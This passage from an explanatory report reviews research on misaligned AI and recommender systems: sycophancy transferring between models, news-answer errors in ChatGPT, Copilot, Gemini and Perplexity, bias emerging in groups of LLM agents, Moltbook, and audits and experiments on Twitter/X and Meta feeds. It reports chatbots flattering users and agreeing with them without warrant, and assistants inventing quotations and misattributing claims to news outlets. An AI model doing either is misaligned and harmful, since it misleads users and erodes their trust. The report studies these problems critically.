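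Flattery can also spread between models without any rater preferring it. Developers may train a new model to prefer the answers of one existing model, called a teacher, to those of another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the new model's rate of flattery strongly tracked the ratio between the two teachers' rates, even when the training data were neutral. Removing flattering examples from the data may therefore not prevent flattery.

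Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the largest effect after training, when a chatbot receives information about its user. They tested 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. Adding a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a user who had a distinct personality also raised it, even if a different user sent the message. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so the increase for real users may be larger or smaller.

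Developers have some ways to reduce flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that, in earlier research on 17 models, larger models and those with more training in reasoning were less prone to it. However, a company may underestimate the problem if it tests a model without the user profiles the model will have in practice.

### Answers to news questions

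When people ask a chatbot about the news, they need to know what happened and where the information came from. Developers train chatbots for several goals. OpenAI's include giving answers that are correct, helpful and safe, and that users like. A user can see at once that an answer is clear and confident, but must open the source to check whether it supports the answer. User ratings are therefore probably a better guide to clarity than to sourcing.

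The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a large test of AI assistants' answers in 2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how journalists from 22 public media organizations, in 18 countries and 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs. The journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July, according to a companion toolkit, and distinguished significant problems from lesser ones.

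| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one problem of any severity | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Significant problem with sourcing | 31% |
| Major problem with accuracy | 20% |

Sourcing problems included missing or misleading references and false claims that assistants attributed to news organizations that had never made them. Accuracy problems included invented details and outdated information. The toolkit also lists flattery as part of a wider problem in which the wording of a question affects the answer too much.

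Gemini did much worse than the others. It had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, according to The Sofia Globe, a Bulgarian news site. The BBC/EBU report found sourcing problems in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers and in less than 25 per cent of every other assistant's. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 per cent for significant problems of any kind. The overall figure of 45 per cent therefore doesn't describe any of the four well.

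The assistants had improved somewhat. An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers to questions about BBC news. The comparable figure in the later study was 37 per cent, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. In October 2025, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Repeated tests matter because these results describe the assistants of mid-2025, and companies have since replaced many of the underlying models.

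The journalists who judged the answers worked for organizations with an interest in how assistants treat their material, and the EBU was using the results to press for stricter enforcement of the law. Independent checks are therefore desirable, but the errors should not be dismissed, since anyone could verify many of them by opening the cited article. More seriously, the error rates do not show whether users would have been better informed by a search engine or a quick look at the headlines.

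The study is also stronger evidence of unreliability than of functional misalignment. An assistant that invents a quotation has failed to do what its developer wanted, and a more accurate assistant would do less harm. The gap between Gemini and its competitors suggests that companies can fix much of the sourcing problem without changing what assistants are for.

### When an answer replaces a visit

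As AI answers improve, they could do more harm to the sites they draw on. A good answer saves the user a visit to the source site, but that site may need visitors to keep producing the information. News sites earn money from readers, Wikipedia needs some of its readers to become editors, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, needs experts who will help strangers.

Suppose a programming forum has 10,000 visitors a day and one in 500 answers somebody's question, so the forum gets 20 new answers a day. Then 4,000 of these visitors stop coming because an AI assistant trained on the forum answers their questions. If they had answered questions at the same rate as the other visitors, the forum would lose eight of its 20 daily answers. People would then wait longer for a reply, and more of them might leave. The assistant would also have fewer human answers about new programming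 languages to learn from.

The loss could also be much smaller. Perhaps the 4,000 people who stop visiting are mostly beginners with common questions, and only one of them would have answered anyone else that day. The forum would then still get 19 answers, and its experts might welcome fewer repeated questions. A site funded by advertising would lose money either way, but a volunteer site could do well with far fewer visitors.

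No single developer has much reason to prevent the harm. A company that sent its users to the forum instead of answering them would annoy those users, while its competitors would keep answering and benefit from whatever the forum produced. Korinek and Balwit would call the damage to the forum an externality. The assistant may do exactly what each user wants and still weaken the forum they all depend on.

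The size of the effect depends partly on how many people use assistants this way. The Sofia Globe, citing the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, reports that 7 per cent of people who follow the news online used AI assistants for it. At that level, assistants alone could not explain a large fall in visits to news sites, though use may be higher for other questions, such as those about programming.

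It is also hard to establish what caused a fall in a site's traffic. Visits may have been declining before assistants became popular. Search engines may have started showing summaries above their links, strict moderators may have driven newcomers away, or the site may already contain answers to most common questions. Automated programs that copy pages can hide a decline by inflating the number of visits, and a site that starts filtering them out can appear to lose readers overnight. Comparing topics would help, because if assistants caused the fall, activity should drop much more on topics where they give good answers than on topics where they are nearly useless.

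### Groups of models with biases of their own

AI agents are language-model systems that can answer questions and also take actions, such as sending messages or buying things. When they deal with each other, they may need shared conventions, as people do. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies how groups of agents arrive at these conventions.

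Each group normally had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a "name" from a list of ten letters. If they chose the same letter, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds. The instructions did not mention a group, so the agents had a reason to match their current partner but not to seek agreement across the group.

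The groups still agreed on a letter. With three of the four models, every agent was using the same one by about the fifteenth population-wide round of play. Groups running the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Across repeated runs of the experiment, some letters won far more often than others, although all were equally useful. In some cases, the individual agents had preferred those letters from the start. But groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 agents also favoured particular letters, even though the individual agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters on their first move.

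To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Across 10,000 trials, an agent running on Llama 3.1 chose M on its first move 50.8 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. It was still neutral overall on its second move, but on its third it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time.

The bias came from how the model responded to its history. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match its partner both times, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. The two histories differ only in the order of the letters, so an unbiased agent would have gone back to its first letter equally often in both. Once M was slightly more common, agents that chose it matched their partners more often. Agents nearly always kept a letter that had just produced a match,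 so M's lead grew, as the early lead did in the urn model with strong feedback.

It does not matter whether a group of agents settles on Q or M. The agents were optimizing their scores by coordinating, and they succeeded. A similar bias could matter if the convention affected people, for instance if AI agents used in hiring agreed on which words describe a strong candidate. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying conventions about gender and race next, but they have not shown that such biases would arise in the same way.

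They also tested how many stubborn agents it took to overturn an established convention. These agents always used the other letter, whatever their partners did. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent of the group. Among the models, it ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents even abandoned the weaker letter with no stubborn agents present.

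### Why testing one model is not enough

A standard test of bias asks one model a question in a fresh conversation. All four models would have passed such a test with Q and M. But the group's bias came from the individual model's uneven response to different histories, so in principle a tester could have found it without running a group.

In practice, there are too many histories to check. With two letters, each round has four possible outcomes, since an agent and its partner each choose one of two letters. An agent that remembers five rounds can therefore have any one of 4⁵, or 1,024, histories. With ten letters, each round has 100 possible outcomes, and there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible histories. Most of them will rarely or never occur, but which ones occur depends on what the other agents do, so the practical way to find out is to run the group.

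Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment in groups as well as in individual agents. Their results show that such a test would be hard to generalize from, because whether a group resists one stubborn agent can depend on the model and the convention. Their experiments also paired copies of a single model at random, whereas agents on the internet run on different models and meet through networks in which some have far more contacts than others.

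### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, looked like a chance to study such a network outside the laboratory. On this forum, modelled on Reddit, AI agents post, comment and vote while people mostly watch. *Form Without Function* (2026), one of several studies of the site, cites a Reuters report from 10 March that Meta had acquired Moltbook.

Moltbook displayed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). More than a million of those agents can't have had a post on the site, so the number of registered agents greatly overstates the number of active authors.

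Agents on Moltbook earn a reputation score called karma, but a high score does not necessarily mean that they learn from each other or hold real conversations. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that the network resembled human ones in overall shape, with short chains of contacts linking its members. But it concludes that the interaction may be a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour, without sustained exchange, or that agents' social behaviour may take forms very different from human conversation.

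Researchers have also disagreed about whether the participants were all agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more cautious, because the site seemed to have weak or no checks on whether an agent or a person operated an account. Linking an agent to its human operator was optional. *Form Without Function* cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control" in its title.

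People's interests seem to have shaped at least some of the activity, judging by the most prominent accounts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks accounts by how often they lie on the shortest path between two others, a measure of how central they are. The top-ranked account described itself as a cultural publication covering fashion, music and art, and another highly ranked account described itself as that publication's "AI editorial voice". Others offered to help agents launch cryptocurrency tokens or do cryptocurrency research. One said it was "speedrunning" karma, or trying to collect it as fast as possible. People probably set up several of these accounts for a purpose, but the descriptions don't show who decided what each post would say.

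Human direction is also a matter of degree. Someone might write a post and submit it through an agent's account, tell an agent what to write about, or give it a personality and a goal and then leave it alone. Each post would count the same in the site's total, so the total can't show what share of posts people directed. Researchers would need the instructions that each agent received to work that out. Without them, they couldn't tell whether a bias across Moltbook came from the models, their interaction or the people who ran the agents. Only a bias from interaction would be the kind that Ashery and colleagues found.

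## Measuring misalignment with audits and observational data

As on Moltbook, researchers who study feeds can count the posts but have to work out why they appeared. If a woman's feed is full of angry posts about immigration, the ranking may favour anger, she may follow angry people, or people may have been angrier than usual that week. An audit tests a system from outside by comparing its output with a baseline, and a well-designed audit can distinguish between some of these explanations.

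Researchers also need a standard, such as users' stated preferences, to measure misalignment, because a count of angry posts can't show that there are too many. Many well-known audits have no such standard, so they show that a feed favours one party or one kind of post but leave readers to decide whether it should.

### Amplification depends on the baseline

Amplification is how much more exposure content gets under an algorithm than under a stated baseline:

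amplification = (share of exposure under the algorithm / share under the baseline) − 1

If angry posts make up 8 per cent of the baseline and 12 per cent of the ranked feed, their amplification is 12/8 − 1, or 50 per cent. A negative figure means the algorithm shows a smaller share of something than the baseline contains.

The figure can change a lot depending on the baseline. In this invented example, angry posts always make up 12 per cent of the woman's ranked feed.

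| Baseline | Angry posts in the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from accounts she follows | 8% | 50% |
| Everything those accounts posted in two weeks | 10% | 20% |
| Posts she says she wants to see | 5% | 140% |
| Feeds of politically mixed test accounts | 15% | −20% |

The 50 per cent measures what the ranking added beyond her own choice of whom to follow. The 140 per cent measures the gap between her feed and what she wanted, part of which may come from her choice of accounts. The −20 per cent shows only that the test accounts' feeds were angrier than hers.

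The choice of baseline also affects what real audits measure. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared what French users saw with everything the accounts they followed had posted over two weeks. Three quarters of the posts in the users' feeds were less than 12 hours old. If the researchers had used only recent posts as the baseline, they would have treated Twitter's choice to favour new material as neutral. About 37 per cent of the tweets came from accounts the user did not follow. These tweets have no natural baseline, because the user never chose a pool of strangers for the algorithm to select from, so the researchers left them out of the amplification figures and described them separately.

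*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used test accounts on X to compare how often left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw each author with how often politically balanced accounts did. The balanced accounts' feeds were also algorithmic, so an author whom X promoted equally to everyone would have zero amplification by this measure.

Ratios can also mislead when numbers are small. An author who appears three times per thousand tweets in left-leaning feeds and never in balanced ones would have infinite amplification. The audit avoids this by adding one to both numbers, which gives (3 + 1)/(0 + 1) − 1, or 300 per cent. That figure reflects a difference of only three tweets per thousand, whereas a rise from 40 to 60 per cent of a feed is a 50 per cent amplification but adds 200 tweets per thousand.

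Jonathan Stray and colleagues concluded in a 2024 review that amplification is not a well-defined measure for most recommender systems, partly because people disagree about the baseline. This is a good reason to distrust amplification figures reported without a baseline, but a weaker objection to a study that states its baseline and draws only the conclusions it supports.

### Separating the algorithm from the user

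Comparing a ranked feed with the newest posts from the same accounts removes the effect of whom the user follows, at least in the short run. Milli and colleagues point out that this leaves open the possibility that users prefer the angriest posts from those accounts but have no way to request them. The algorithm would then be giving them what they would have chosen with finer controls. To rule this out, researchers have to ask users what they want.

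People can easily blame an algorithm for users' choices, as the case of YouTube shows. Research found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there. In 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had automated accounts replay real people's viewing histories and compared these with accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the recommendations led to more moderate content than people chose for themselves, especially for those who watched a lot of partisan videos.

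### What each method can see

| Method | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | Control over everything the account does | Real people's histories and opinions |
| Feeds donated through browser extensions | What real users saw | People who don't volunteer, and usually phones |
| Platform data | Very large samples, sometimes with a control group | Whatever the company doesn't record or share |
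| Surveys joined to feeds | Users' own judgements of particular posts | How people react when nobody is asking |

Researchers can run test accounts, also called sock puppets, without a company's help. But according to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), most platforms forbid such accounts in their terms of service, and some recommender systems may detect them and treat them differently. Their histories also differ from those of real users. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of YouTube, gives the example of an account that has only ever watched videos promoting misinformation, which hardly anyone does.

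Small choices in setting up a test account can affect an audit's results. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021) found that the first accounts a bot followed strongly affected its later political alignment. Bots that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the right, while those that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre. In a 2024 simulation, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that changing the number of accounts a bot followed, or the length of its browsing sessions, could alter the conclusions about the same platform.

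Donated feeds don't rely on artificial user histories, but researchers have to find donors. The 463 people who donated their feeds to the French audit had heard about it through newspapers, radio or adverts on Twitter, and got a report on the political diversity of their feeds in return. The audit's browser extension worked only on desktop computers. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) notes that platforms may not cooperate with data donation projects.

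Bouchaud and colleagues found that Twitter amplified toxic and emotional tweets, but also nearly doubled the share of tweets from accounts with the fewest followers. Among left and centre-left participants, the ranking amplified tweets from like-minded accounts by about 21 per cent. Among centre-right participants, it reduced tweets from like-minded accounts by about 24 per cent and amplified tweets from accounts further to the right by 88 per cent. Only 33 participants were centre-right, and the plausible range for the 88 per cent figure is 31 to 168 per cent.

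Platforms can provide data on far more people, often through a software interface called an API. Meßmer and Degeling note that audits using this data depend on what the company decides to share. A missing variable can be crucial. Without view counts, for example, researchers can't tell whether a post's 200 likes came from 1,000 viewers or 100,000, a hundredfold difference in the rate of liking. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* used tweets from 2007 to 2019 without view counts, and acknowledges that it therefore could not separate how people reacted to each tweet from how many had seen it.

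Audits go out of date, whatever their method. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, says that audits commonly suffer from low reproducibility, short-lived results and a focus on a few platforms, the United States and English.

### Twitter's experiment on political amplification

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), the best-known audit of political content in a social media feed, used data that only Twitter had. When the company introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it left a randomly chosen 1 per cent of users with the chronological one. The study compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. Several of the researchers worked at Twitter, and Hardt was a paid consultant. PNAS published the study in 2022.

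Researchers followed tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries from April to August 2020. They measured reach, the number of users in each group who encountered at least one of a party's tweets. A user encountered a tweet if half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, but in six of the seven countries it increased the main right-wing party's reach more than the main left-wing party's. The gap was largest in Canada, where ranking increased the Conservatives' reach by 167 per cent and the Liberals' by 43 per cent. In Britain the increases were 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant.

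However, the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification for individual politicians. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose each party has two politicians, and ranking raises every politician's reach from 10 to 20 per cent of users.

| | Party's chronological reach | Party's ranked reach | Party's amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left: separate audiences become identical | 20% | 20% | 0% |
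| Right: identical audiences become separate | 10% | 40% | 300% |

These numbers are invented and extreme, but they show that the party figures depend on how much audiences overlap as well as on how much the algorithm promotes each politician. It is fair to summarize the study as finding that Twitter showed right-wing parties to more additional people, but not that it promoted politicians for being right-wing.

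The study also found that ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country, which counts against the idea that ranking always favours extremes. For American news, the result depended on which company rated the outlets. With AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets on both sides more than centrist ones. With Ad Fontes ratings, it amplified the most left-wing outlets by only 10.5 per cent, less than most other categories.

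Huszár and colleagues think they probably underestimated the effect of ranking, because people with the chronological feed still saw tweets that people with the ranked feed had shared. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking kept changing, partly in response to the experiment. The researchers could not say why the right gained more, but suggested the parties might use Twitter differently.

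The data are six years old and predate Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The study also had no standard for what a feed should do. A ranking should perhaps amplify the parties equally, but users might want more of one party, or one party might post more useful tweets. The study therefore established a political imbalance but not misalignment.

### What users thought of the tweets they got

Milli and colleagues added the missing standard by asking people about the tweets in their own feeds. They recruited American adults from 11 to 27 February 2023 through a website that pays research participants. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts.

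A browser extension copied the ten ranked tweets while covering the page so that participants couldn't read them in advance. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets through Twitter's API. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and rated the author's emotions and their own. If the tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

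The table shows how ranked tweets differed from chronological ones.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | 0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | 0.27 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | 0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | 0.37 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | 0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
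| Reader's feelings about their own side | 0.08 |

If ratings in both feeds followed bell curves of the same width, the 0.75 SD increase in anger would mean that a random political tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70 per cent of the time. The 0.24 SD increase in hostility would mean that the ranked tweet was more hostile about 57 per cent of the time. The increase in anger was therefore large, but users would find it hard to notice the increase in hostility in a single visit.

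One of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms keep the rankings that bring users back. The feed did leave people slightly happier, by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. A feed can apparently keep people coming back by intensifying both positive and negative emotions.

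Readers might misjudge an author's emotions or politics, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, which produced similar results. The findings also held when they counted only the first five tweets. But the participants were unusual. Fifty-three per cent were under 35 and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 33 per cent and 43 per cent of Twitter users in a national survey.

This audit measures misalignment as well as anger because it includes users' judgements about political tweets. Twitter's ranking selected angrier political tweets, and users wanted them less, which is evidence against the idea that the ranking was carrying out their considered wishes. The gap was small, though, and people who answer questions about some twenty tweets may get tired or give more respectable answers than they would while scrolling.

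The measure of feelings is also narrow, because participants reported how they felt about the other side right after reading a tweet, and the effect may have faded within hours. A randomized experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant change in people's general feelings towards the other side.

### Values on X and the weight of a reply

Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm amplified values that conflicted with its users' own. They suggest this is partly because people may reply to angry tweets even when they don't want to see them. The 715 participants, matched to the American population by ethnicity, gender and party, installed a browser extension in September and October 2024.

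A language model trained on human ratings identified which of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values each post expressed. The researchers estimated that, among posts from accounts a participant followed, those expressing obedience to rules, security or tradition were more likely to reach the "For You" feed, while those expressing caring, dependability or concern for everyone were less likely.

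Participants' values broadly matched the accounts they followed but not what the algorithm amplified, and participants underestimated this mismatch. Republicans thought the amplified values matched theirs somewhat (a correlation of 0.16), and Democrats thought they barely did (0.03). The actual correlations were −0.04 for Republicans and −0.23 for Democrats.

The average correlation with the amplified values is weak (−0.15), and the standard is debatable because someone can value tradition highly without wanting to read about it. The amplification estimates also come from a statistical model of many people's feeds, so they describe the algorithm's general tendency better than any one person's experience.

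To explain the mismatch, the researchers recorded what people did for 24 hours and correlated people's own values with the values in the posts they engaged with.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but also replied to posts they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of these actions, but X's algorithm may have given them much more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest that a loop may form in which Democrats argue with posts that offend their values, and the algorithm treats these replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts.

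The evidence for this loop is thin. The data contain 961 actions by 149 people, so 6.8 per cent is only about 65 replies. The figure of up to 27 times the weight of a like for a reply comes from code that Twitter published in 2023, more than a year before the feeds in the study. CSMaP's reading of that code implies 54 times. The study also found that the posts with the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. An algorithm that favoured generally popular posts could therefore produce the same party gap without learning from anyone's angry replies. Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test the loop experimentally.

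After the study came out in August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but wrote that "this is no longer true", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that people had seen posts designed to enrage them mainly because of the algorithm's prediction of replies. The previous month, X had given that prediction "a 15x boost" when a friend wrote the post, and he claimed that this cut such content by an order of magnitude.

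Bier's account supports part of the proposed loop, since he says angry replies led X to show people more of the same. His claim about the improvement is harder to assess because he gave no data. The "15x" also doesn't obviously match the published weights. In JOPR's reading of the August code, a reply's weight rises from 5 to 20 when the author and reader follow each other, an increase of 15 points but only fourfold. A change made in July 2026 can't contradict findings about feeds from 2024, but researchers would need new feeds to know whether the mismatch remains.

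### Seven platforms compared

Most of these results come from Twitter or X, and a pattern found there may not hold elsewhere. For *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (2025), Mosleh, Allen and Rand collected nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, mostly from January 2024. They measured the quality of each of 11,520 sites using ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics.

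The study compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user. If Maria has 50,000 followers and shares good newspapers, while Tom has 50 and shares conspiracy sites, comparing her posts with his would mostly reflect the difference in the size of their audiences. Comparing Maria's posts with each other shows whether she gets more likes and reshares when she links to a worse site.

No political side had a general advantage. News got more engagement on platforms where most of the news shared its political leaning, whether conservative or liberal. This doesn't refute the 2020 Twitter experiment, which measured who saw tweets, while Mosleh and colleagues measured how people reacted to posts. But the finding makes it risky to conclude from Twitter that social media as a whole favours the right.

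The pattern was more consistent for news quality. On all seven platforms, users got more engagement when they linked to lower-quality sites, with about 7 per cent more for the worst sites than for the best. High-quality news still got far more engagement in total because people shared much more of it. Much of the 7 per cent difference came from weak engagement with major newspapers such as The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, and paywalls did not explain it.

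The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking can't be necessary for it. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that people may simply prefer novel, negative or moralizing stories. An algorithm that ranks by engagement could still turn this small preference into extra exposure. On X, the only one of the seven platforms with view counts, lower-quality links also got more views, but the relationship was only a fifth as strong as for engagement. Either X's ranking was limiting the reach of some of these posts, or the people who engaged with them had few followers to share them with.

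The study was observational. It rated the quality of whole sites rather than individual articles, so a careful report on a low-quality site counted as low quality. The study also left out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, where far more people spend their time.

### Access to data under EU law

Mosleh and colleagues could not include Facebook and Instagram on equal terms with other platforms because Meta's library for researchers covered only public groups and pages and limited how fast they could collect posts. The EU wrote Article 40 of its Digital Services Act partly to make research less dependent on platforms' decisions about data access. The article applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

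Researchers can apply directly to a platform company for publicly visible data, such as posts and their like counts. They must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. Both academics and researchers at non-profit organizations qualify. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

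Access to non-public data became possible in practice on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. It works like this:

1. A researcher at a research organization applies to a national regulator, explaining which data the project needs and how the team will protect them. Ireland's regulator makes the final decision for Meta, TikTok and X, which have their EU headquarters there.
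2. If the regulator approves the researcher and the project, it sends the company a formal request.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to change the request.
4. The researcher gets access under the conditions in the request, and must later publish the results free of charge.

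A team could use this process to request every post that X considered for a sample of European users, the predictions it made and the posts it showed. The data would cover use on phones and provide a much better baseline than ten recent tweets. They would include what users thought of the posts only if X had asked them; otherwise, the researchers would need to run their own survey. The researchers also couldn't get a chronological feed if X had never generated or stored one.

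Much of the existing research also gains little from the law. A study of American users, like those by Milli and Epstein and their colleagues, would have to show that it helped people understand a risk in the EU. Journalists without a post at a research organization can't apply for non-public data. Applications also take time, so a team may receive data about a ranking that no longer exists. X changed at least one of its published weights twice within weeks of releasing them in August 2026. And a company's records show only what it did, so researchers need experiments to find out how the same people would have reacted to a different feed.

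## Measuring effects with experiments on real platforms

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who chose X's chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college education and more likely to read hard news on X than people who kept the algorithmic one. If the two groups also disagreed about immigration, that alone would not show whether the feeds were responsible.

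A field experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning real users to different feeds. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment probably caused the difference. An experiment can therefore go beyond an audit of what a feed shows users and measure how it affects them.

Some participants switch back to the feed they prefer. Researchers usually still count them in their assigned group, because people who switch back probably differ from people who don't. This tends to make the measured effect a little smaller.

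### How to read an effect

Researchers report the results of experiments on feeds in three main units. If 33 per cent of one group and 41 per cent of another hold an opinion, the difference is 8 percentage points, and the opinion is 24 per cent more common in the second group.

Researchers often measure feelings about a political party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). An average rise of 2 degrees could mean that everyone warmed by 2 degrees, or that one person in ten warmed by 20 and the rest didn't change.

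Effects expressed in standard deviations (SD) can be compared across different answer scales. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 SD moves the average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of the comparison group. For a yes-or-no opinion held by a share p of people, one SD is √(p(1 − p)). If a third of people hold the opinion, one SD is about 47 percentage points, so a 7-point shift is about 0.15 SD. If feelings about a party have an SD of 20 degrees, a 2-degree shift is 0.1 SD.

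An experiment can find no significant effect without ruling out a large one. Suppose two experiments both estimate an effect of 0.01 SD, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.04 in the first and from −0.30 to 0.32 in the second. Both ranges include zero, so neither effect is significant, but only the first range excludes a large effect.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, together ran the largest early experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random group of users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content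 and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

The researchers found no significant change in participants' affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, they had predicted that a chronological feed would leave people knowing less about the campaign.

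One possible reason average hostility stayed the same is that the changes offset each other. More political content might have increased people's hostility to the other side while less incivility reduced it. The experiment made all the changes at once, so it can't separate their effects.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested a narrower change. They first looked at the feeds of adult American Facebook users. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 per cent from those with the opposite leaning. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

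The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources, including non-political posts, lower in the treated users' feeds. Those sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. Most of the posts that replaced them came from sources with no clear leaning, so the treated users did not see many more posts from opposing sources. The treated users also saw less content with uncivil language, and they were more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they did see.

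The treatment had no detectable effect on any of the eight attitudes measured after the election, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction on each. The treatment failed briefly when a technical fault increased exposure to like-minded sources on 2 and 3 November, the day before the election and election day. However, two days out of three months are unlikely to explain the result.

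Meta's involvement is a reason for caution. Under the terms of the collaboration, the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan, controlled the text, and took no payment. Meta could not block publication. These terms protected the analysis, but they did not prevent Meta from changing the platform during the experiments.

### The dispute over Facebook's normal feed

Critics later objected that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims about voter fraud. The control group in the chronological-feed experiment may therefore have seen an algorithmic feed with less misinformation than usual.

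Suppose untrustworthy sources normally supply 6 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 4 per cent of a chronological one. If emergency measures lower the algorithmic feed's share to 3 per cent, an experiment run while they are in place will find that the algorithm reduces exposure to untrustworthy sources, although it normally increases exposure.

This is a serious problem for claims about how Facebook's algorithm usually affects misinformation. It is less clear what it means for the findings on attitudes. The two feeds still differed a good deal without changing people's attitudes, but the usual algorithm might have differed from the chronological feed in ways that mattered more. The objection is weaker against the experiment on like-minded sources, because emergency changes that applied to everyone would not have removed the large gap between its two groups.

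The problem isn't confined to Meta. Gauthier and colleagues warn that any platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Gauthier and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample contains the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

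About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, X's default. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table shows average results at the end of the experiment.

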